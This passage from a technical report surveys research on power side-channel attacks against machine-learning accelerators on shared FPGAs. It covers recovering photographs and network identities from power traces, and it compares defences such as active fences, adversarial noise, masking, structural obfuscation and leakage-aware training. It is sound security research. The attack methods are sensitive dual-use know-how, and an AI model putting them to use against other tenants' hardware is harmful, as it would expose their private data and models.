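*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* tested this on photographs from ImageNet. The researchers used a PYNQ-Z2 board and built only one of the 64 filters in VGG-19's first layer. A TDC recorded the voltage as the filter moved across colour images of 224 × 224 pixels.

If an accelerator processes red, green and blue at the same time, the sensor records only their combined effect, so the picture is greyscale. The researchers used colourising software to add plausible colours. They measured how closely the pictures matched the originals using structural similarity, which is 1 for identical images. The average score was 0.417 both before and after colourising. The software had invented the colours, so they made the pictures look better but not more accurate.

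An accelerator that processes the three colours one after another leaks more information, since the attacker can record each colour separately. For the three most colourful photographs, taking the colours from the power trace instead of inventing them reduced the squared error by roughly a quarter.

Part of the remaining error comes from low resolution rather than power measurement. The filter's output has only 222 × 222 values, while some of the original photographs had more than a million pixels. When the researchers shrank the originals to that size and enlarged them again, the resulting images had an average similarity of 0.781 to the originals. The attacks averaged 0.420, so noise and invented colour account for much of the error, but no attack at this resolution could have reached 1.

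These pictures also rely on the assumption that the power draw follows a pixel's brightness. In reality, it depends more on the number of ones in the pixel's binary value. A person could not tell a brightness of 127 from one of 128, but the two affect the power draw very differently because 127 is 01111111 in binary, with seven ones, and 128 is 10000000, with only one. The researchers therefore tried a more realistic version of the attack, in which they recovered the number of ones in each pixel, from zero to eight, and trained classifiers to recognise photographs in that form.

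In a simulation without measurement noise, the best classifier picked the right class out of 1,000 for 74% of 50,000 photographs. With real power traces from nine photographs, six with high contrast and three with low contrast, the best classifier recognised only four, and none recognised a low-contrast one. Each high-contrast photograph was recognised by at least one of the seven trained classifiers, but not always the same one, so an attacker who did not know the answer could not tell which classifier to believe.

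Four out of nine is far better than guessing among 1,000 classes, so the traces contained information about the photographs. But the conditions were very favourable. Besides amplifying the signal, the researchers slowed the accelerator to 25 megahertz, which gave the sensor about 42 readings for each output value. They estimate that real cloud accelerators run at 100 to 300 megahertz. At 200 megahertz, the same sensor would take only about five readings per value. The other 63 filters and the later layers would also add their own activity.

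The sensor's memory could hold readings for only half an image, so the victim had to process the same photograph twice. Copying the readings off the board took about 33 minutes per image, though a faster connection would solve that problem.

The boards that outsiders can measure today are poor targets for this attack. Recording half an image took 21 milliseconds, but the current monitors in *AmpereBleed* update only every 35 milliseconds by default. An ordinary program reading these monitors might learn which network a board is running, but it could not follow the pixels of an image. Following the pixels requires a fast sensor on the chip, and Amazon does not let one customer put a sensor on another's FPGA.

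### Using the same sensors for protection

Someone monitoring their own accelerator does not have this access problem. An F2 customer controls all the logic outside the shell and can include sensors in the design, as long as the sensors pass Amazon's checks. But an owner who wants to test whether a real service is running a stolen copy of their network would need the provider's help to get the readings.

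Power measurements could also reveal that someone has substituted one network for another. A hospital that has approved a network for examining scans could record the network's power draw when the device is installed and check later that the draw still matches. Comparing a checksum of the stored file is simpler and detects even a single changed weight, but it cannot show what the chip is computing. A power measurement might catch an intruder who replaced the network in memory after the file had passed its check.

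A customer who pays for predictions from a large network might want to know whether the service has switched to a smaller and cheaper one. This should be easier to detect than a copy with different weights. The customer would still have to persuade the service or the cloud provider to share its power readings.

The research group in Karlsruhe has also used on-chip sensors to detect inputs that a network was not trained to handle. A network trained to read digits still outputs a digit when given a picture of a shoe, possibly with high confidence. Meyers's detector is meant to warn the operator in such cases, though a pirate might also use it to filter out an owner's challenges. In his test, it flagged all the random noise but only a third of the distorted digits.

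The detector also rejected 5% of ordinary digits. At that rate, a factory camera that checked one part per second would raise about three false alarms per minute. That would be too many if each alarm stopped the production line, but it might be acceptable if the camera took another photograph instead. The detector is small enough that a designer could add it to an accelerator with little extra hardware.

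In 2026, Meyers and two colleagues applied the same idea to hardware faults in binary networks. Radiation or ageing can change a bit or damage part of a circuit, and the network may then give wrong answers without any obvious sign of a fault. One traditional solution is to build the circuit twice and compare the results, which roughly doubles the hardware. The Karlsruhe detector instead uses a classifier to look for unusual voltage changes during normal operation, and Meyers describes the extra hardware it needs as minimal.

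Some faults are probably much easier to detect this way than others. If one of the 50,176 gates in the first layer of the digit reader got stuck, the number of ones would change by at most one, which would be almost impossible to notice and probably wouldn't change the network's answer. A fault in a part that many neurons share would have a larger effect on both the power draw and the answer. In a heavily folded accelerator, even one stuck gate could disturb many calculations, because several neurons use the same gate in turn.

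A sensor that protects an accelerator can also help a spy who obtains its readings. The designer can reduce this risk by putting the classifier on the chip next to the sensor and sending only an alarm off the chip. The ownership test is harder to protect this way because the owner normally needs the power readings themselves. A provider could share only the total for each challenge, which would be enough to calculate a matching rate but would hide the detailed pattern needed to recover inputs.

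## How can an accelerator be made harder to identify, and at what cost?

A defender can restrict who reads the power draw, keep sensors off the chip, obscure the signal, or change the network so that its power draw reveals less. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) point out in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that designers cannot simply remove the leak as they would correct a mistake, because the power a digital circuit draws inherently depends on the data it processes. Researchers have tested most defences only against attacks that recover encryption keys or input images. A defence that works against those attacks can still do little to hide which network is running.

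### Restricting access

The simplest defence is to let only privileged software read a board's current monitors. Zhang and colleagues recommend this against *AmpereBleed* but warn that ordinary programs use the same readings to track performance, detect faults and manage the system. Manufacturers would have to update the driver or kernel on every affected device, and older devices that no longer receive updates would stay exposed.

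A manufacturer might instead give ordinary programs a rounded reading, but the rounding would have to be very coarse. In *AmpereBleed*, the power reading was about 29 times as coarse as the current reading and was still enough to identify the network in 98.9% of tests. A monitor that reported only "low", "medium" or "high" would reveal much less, since a steady reading would at best narrow 39 networks to about 13. A privileged program could also read the monitors itself and pass on only alarms.

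Renting each customer a whole FPGA, as Amazon does, keeps other customers' sensors off the chip without any change to the accelerator. But a customer whose accelerator fills 30% of the chip still pays for the other 70%, which sits idle, so researchers keep working on ways to share FPGAs.

### Checking designs for sensors

A provider that shares its chips can inspect each design before loading it. Gnad, Rapp and colleagues proposed checks for circuits that could spy on a neighbouring circuit or cause faults in its calculations. A rule against long carry chains would catch TDCs but also reject many harmless designs, and a narrower rule would miss new kinds of sensor. *Evaluating, Exploiting, and Hiding Power Side-Channel Leakage of Remote FPGAs*, a thesis from EPFL, presents a sensor built from ordinary routing and concludes that detecting sensor circuits is not a scalable way to guarantee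 security.

Strict checks would also reject the sensors that customers put in their own designs to detect faults or unusual inputs.

Some spying circuits identify their neighbours from data traffic instead of power. *Gotcha! I Know What You are Doing on the FPGA Cloud* (Fang, Miao and colleagues, 2023) describes one that repeatedly wrote to the host server's memory over PCIe, the link between the server and the FPGA, while a program timed each block of writes. The writes slowed down when a neighbouring circuit used the link too, and the pattern of slowdowns served as a fingerprint. On Intel's DevCloud, a random forest identified the neighbouring circuit with about 90% accuracy when it came from a known list, and about 80% when unknown circuits could also appear.

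A design check could not distinguish such a circuit from any other that writes a lot of data, and defences that act on the power signal would not affect it. The provider could reserve a fixed share of the link for each customer, but unused capacity would be wasted. The method might struggle to distinguish two networks that process the same photographs, because both would use the same amount of data for each photograph and differ only in speed.

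### Separate power supplies

Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal called ISO-TENANT, by Ahmed and Bobda, that would give each tenant an isolated power supply. A burst of activity in one tenant's circuit would no longer lower its neighbour's voltage. Current commercial FPGAs have only one power delivery network for each supply voltage, so this defence needs new chips.

Giving each tenant a separate power supply also would not stop *AmpereBleed*, which reads current instead of voltage. Separate supplies could even help a spy if each had its own readable monitor, because the readings would no longer mix the activity of several tenants.

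### Active fences

An active fence is a group of circuits, placed between the victim's part of the chip and the attacker's, that deliberately waste power. Some fences switch on and off at random to add noise. Others respond to a sensor and are meant to keep the total power constant. Suppose an accelerator draws 1, 5, 3 and 3 units of power at four successive moments. A perfect levelling fence would draw 4, 0, 2 and 2, for a total of 5 each time, and average consumption would rise from 3 units to 5. A real fence reacts with a delay, so short spikes would still appear in the total.

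Glamočanin, Kostić and colleagues, in *Active Wire Fences for Multitenant FPGAs*, compared two random fences around an AES encryption circuit. The first consisted of ring oscillators. In the second, each ring oscillator also drove a long wire, which wastes more power for the same area. Both fences took up as much of the chip as the circuit they protected. With a TDC placed close to the victim, the team counted the traces needed to recover the whole key:

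| Protection | Traces needed | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 30,000 | – |
| Ring-oscillator fence | 1 million | 33 times |
| Wire fence | More than 6 million | More than 200 times |

The original active fence, from 2019, doubled the area and raised power consumption by 50%, according to Yan, Chang and Zhang (2023) in *Defense against ML-based Power Side-channel Attacks on DNN Accelerators with Adversarial Attacks*. Glamočanin and colleagues report that an attacker needed about 60 times as many traces with the fence, but Yan and colleagues put the figure at 167.

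These increases matter less when the secret is a network's identity. The MERCURY attack recovered a sequence of layers from a single trace. If a wire fence raised that to 200 traces and each inference took a millisecond, an attacker could collect them in a fifth of a second. The real increase could be quite different, because a large network's layers leave a much stronger signal than one byte of a key. A stronger signal also requires a larger fence, which may not fit on the chip. One of Meyers's accelerators, with its sensors, filled about 75% of the chip.

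A random fence may do even less against the board's current monitors. If the fence changes 10 million times per second and the monitor averages over most of its 35-millisecond interval, each reading averages hundreds of thousands of random values. The fence would then add a nearly constant current, and the differences between networks would remain in the readings.

A fence's random numbers also need to be hard to predict. The fence in the wire experiment took them from a 7-bit generator, which has only 128 possible states and so must repeat within 128 steps. An attacker who worked out the sequence could subtract much of the noise. A generator with more bits would fix this with little extra hardware.

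### Noise designed to mislead a classifier

The clearest test of a defence against network identification comes from Yan and colleagues, all three of whom had also worked on MERCURY. MERCURY uses a neural network to identify layers from power traces. Their defence, AIAShield, uses adversarial inputs, which are small changes to the trace that make the attacker's network misidentify the layers.

The defender first trains a stand-in for the attacker's network on power traces from an identical board, then calculates when extra noise would increase the stand-in's errors most. During each inference, 2,048 ring oscillators in 32 separately controlled sets produce that noise. The oscillators increased the number of lookup tables in the NVDLA accelerator by about 10%.

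The team tested this on 200 random networks for each of two tasks, reading digits and classifying small photographs. They scored the recovered layer sequences as in the MERCURY experiments, where the error without a defence was 2% for digits and 16% for photographs. With noise from a single set of ring oscillators, the error was between 76% and 81%, even when the set was at a distance from the attacker's sensor. With 14 sets, the error exceeded 100%, which is possible because the attacker can also report layers that the network does not have.

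A second version of AIAShield is designed to make the attacker recover one specific structure that performs badly. The researchers found this structure by running an automatic search for good networks in reverse. The table compares this version with three other kinds of noise, all from the same ring oscillators at full strength. The last two columns show how accurate the recovered structures were after training. The victims' networks averaged 95.4% on digits and 60.3% on photographs.

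| Noise | Layer error, digits | Layer error, photographs | Accuracy of copy, digits | Accuracy of copy, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 95% | 37% | 96.1% | 51.8% |
| Sine wave with random variation | 73% | 75% | 96.2% | 63.0% |
| Sensor-controlled fence | 98% | 74% | 97.3% | 51.5% |
| AIAShield | 98% | 75% | 93.8% | 42.9% |

The fence hid the layers as well as AIAShield did. AIAShield's advantage in this comparison was that it left the attacker with a worse network. This advantage matters if the attacker wants to copy a good design, but not if the attacker only wants to know which network is running.

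AIAShield also worked against four attackers whose classifiers differed from the defender's stand-in. The published results do not include a harder test, in which the attacker retrains on traces recorded with the noise switched on. Yan and colleagues calculate one noise pattern for each protected network and reuse it for every inference, although *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* describes the noise as dependent on the input and therefore harder to learn. An attacker could buy a camera with this protection, record its traces and learn to recognise the network together with its noise.

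### Masking

Masking hides a value by splitting it into random parts called shares. To store a secret bit *b*, the circuit draws a random bit *r* and keeps *r* and *b* XOR *r*, which is 1 if the two bits differ:

| Secret bit | Shares if *r* = 0 | Shares if *r* = 1 | Average number of ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |

An attacker who averages many traces learns nothing about the bit, because the average is 1 either way. But the spread still differs, because a secret 1 always gives exactly one 1, while a secret 0 gives either none or two. Yan and colleagues argue that machine-learning classifiers can use such differences.

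Masking works well for additions, since a circuit can add each set of shares separately. Masking activation functions takes far more resources, because they depend on the sign of the complete sum, which cannot be determined from either share alone. Designers have masked neural networks since at least *MaskedNet (2019)*. According to Yan and colleagues, two later masked designs for binary networks needed 430% and 540% more lookup tables, and 580% and 680% more flip-flops, than the unprotected circuits. A masked custom chip needed only 64% more area but had an energy overhead of 5.5 times.

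Despite this overhead, masking does not hide a network's structure. A masked layer with 64 neurons still does twice as many calculations as one with 32, and the layers still run in the same order. An outsider with recordings of masked networks could probably still recognise them.

### Disguising the structure

Another group of defences changes the sequence of operations without changing the network's outputs. For example, a compiler could split a layer of 64 neurons into two layers of 32 and join their outputs, or insert a layer that copies its input. An attacker who identifies the layers correctly then recovers the altered structure instead of the designer's original.

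*NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) searches for combinations of such changes with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates. It made ResNet-18 look like a network that differed from it by 44 layers, while slowing it by only 2%. *DNN-Alias* (Morid Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023) instead makes all of a network's layers produce similar traces. In tests on 700 random networks running on graphics processors, existing attacks could not recover the originals accurately. *NNReArch* (2022) rearranges the operations that the VTA accelerator carries out on an FPGA, but it defends against attacks that use electromagnetic emissions, not remote power measurements.

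These defences add little overhead, and they address network structure directly. However, Yan and colleagues note that the structures recovered from networks disguised by NeurObfuscator were sometimes 2.5% more accurate than the originals. A fixed disguise also has the same weakness as a fixed noise pattern. If a disguised ResNet-18 always produces the same trace, an attacker who has recorded that trace can recognise the network as easily as an undisguised one.

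### Training a network to leak less

Meyers and four colleagues tried to reduce the leak by changing only the weights. They first reproduced the Power2Picture attack, which turns power traces into images, on a FINN accelerator that reads digits. They then wanted to train the victim's network to draw the same power for every image. Training needs a gradient, and nobody can calculate one through a physical chip. The team therefore worked in three steps:

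1. They recorded traces for many combinations of images and weights.
2. They trained a second network, the surrogate, to predict the trace from the image and the weights.
3. They kept the surrogate fixed and retrained the victim's network, penalising both wrong answers and predicted traces that strayed from a constant target, such as the average of all traces.

In simplified form, the retraining minimises

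$$L = L_{\text{classification}} + \lambda \cdot \text{mean}\left[(\text{predicted trace} - \text{target})^2\right]$$

where λ sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for a flatter trace.

The first step requires many different sets of weights, so the team streamed the weights into the accelerator instead of building them into the circuit. Streaming causes extra activity, which hides part of the leak even without retraining. To measure the attack's success, the team gave the recovered images to the victim's original classifier and measured its accuracy, which would be 10% if it were guessing.

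| Version | Recovered images classified correctly | Structural similarity to originals | Average pixel difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights built into the circuit | 65.75% | 0.56 | 26.73 |
| Weights streamed | 38.70% | 0.34 | 32.19 |
| Weights streamed, after retraining | 22.07% | 0.25 | 35.15 |

The victim's network lost less than 1% of its accuracy, and the retrained weights needed no extra hardware or running time.

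Meyers reports the improvement as both 66% and 43%. The first figure compares 22.07% with the 65.75% for built-in weights, so it includes the effect of streaming. The second is a fairer measure of retraining because it compares 22.07% with the 38.70% for streamed weights without retraining. The thesis also gives a 29.8% reduction for streaming alone, but the accuracies it reports give 41%. Some of the leak remains, since 22% is more than twice the rate for guessing, and Meyers presents the method as an addition to other protection.

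The experiment did not test whether the retrained network was harder to identify, and there is reason to expect that it was easier. The training makes one network's traces alike for all images without making them resemble another network's traces. A profiling classifier might recognise the network more easily when its traces vary less.

### Changing the pixels

*ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs*, the October 2026 study of recovered photographs, also tested a defence that alters the image before the accelerator processes it. The attacker sees roughly how many ones each pixel's binary value contains, so the defence uses a fixed table to replace every brightness value with one that has a different number of ones. Each replacement differs from the original by at most 30, 60 or 90 levels out of 255, depending on the limit chosen.

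The rule for choosing replacements reduced the victim's accuracy more than the attacker's, because it changed the number of ones by only one per pixel but moved the brightness by nearly the full limit. At the 30-level limit, a VGG-19 attacker's accuracy fell from 63.6% to 60.6%, while a VGG-19 victim's fell from 72.4% to 28.5%. The accuracy of the most robust victim, a newer network called ConvNeXt, fell from 84.1% to 73.2%. At the 90-level limit, the VGG-19 victim's accuracy was only 2.4%.

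The table is also public and never changes, so attackers can apply it to their own training images and retrain. At the 90-level limit, where the defence had hurt attackers most, all five improved after retraining. The largest gain was from 45.5% to 56.5%. The researchers obtained these figures in software on 50,000 photographs, without recording power.

A rule that favoured swaps such as 127 for 128 might work better, because they barely change the brightness but greatly change the number of ones. The researchers calculate that, at the 30-level limit, such a rule would change the brightness by 15.6 levels and the number of ones by 3.5 on average, but they have not tested it. They also expect a lasting defence would have to vary the replacements at random or from image to image. Even then, it would protect only the photographs, not the network's structure.

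### Hiding from spies and hiding from owners

Meyers describes power leakage as having a "dual role", because both attackers and people who want to check what a chip is doing can use it. A pirate who wants to hide a stolen network can use any defence that an honest company can use against spies.

Several defences would probably hinder the owner more than the spy. Masking makes the average power independent of the weights, so high and low challenges would probably draw the same total on average. The owner would then find no match, but a spy could still recognise the network by its structure. Side-channel-aware training might have a similar effect if it also flattened the response to challenges, but it may not, because challenges differ greatly from the images used in that training.

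Noise hinders both of them, but the owner already needs many more measurements without it. The owner's test takes 5,120 inferences. If a wire fence multiplied that number by 200, as in the encryption experiment, the owner would have to send about a million requests. That would take 28 hours at ten requests per second, and the pirate would almost certainly notice.

| Defence | Likely effect on an outsider with known examples | Likely effect on the owner's test |
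|---|---|---|
| Restricted current monitors | Stops ordinary programs | Little, since these monitors are too slow for it anyway |
| Whole chip for each customer | Stops other customers' sensors | Owner needs the provider's help |
| Random fence | More traces needed | Many more requests needed |
| Masking | Little | Probably prevents a match |
| Disguised structure | Misleads until the outsider records the disguised version | Unclear, since extra operations change the total power |
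| Side-channel-aware training | Little, or makes recognition easier | May weaken the response to challenges |

These are predictions, because nobody appears to have run the owner's test on a protected accelerator. If they are right, a failed match would be hard for an owner to interpret, because a flat or noisy response could come from a pirate hiding a copy or from a hospital protecting its patients' scans.

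An owner and a licensee can avoid much of this conflict by choosing a defence that a trusted party can undo. If a fence generates its random numbers from a secret starting value, anyone who has the value can calculate the noise and subtract much of it. The licensee could also switch the fence off during an agreed test, or let the owner record reference traces with the protection running.

A pirate will not agree to any of this, but the provider's rules may limit what they can build. Amazon's ban on closed loops also prevents customers from building a fence out of ordinary ring oscillators. Glamočanin and colleagues note that power-wasting circuits can be built without such loops but are typically less effective. Masking doesn't require any banned circuits, so a pirate with enough room on the chip could still use it.
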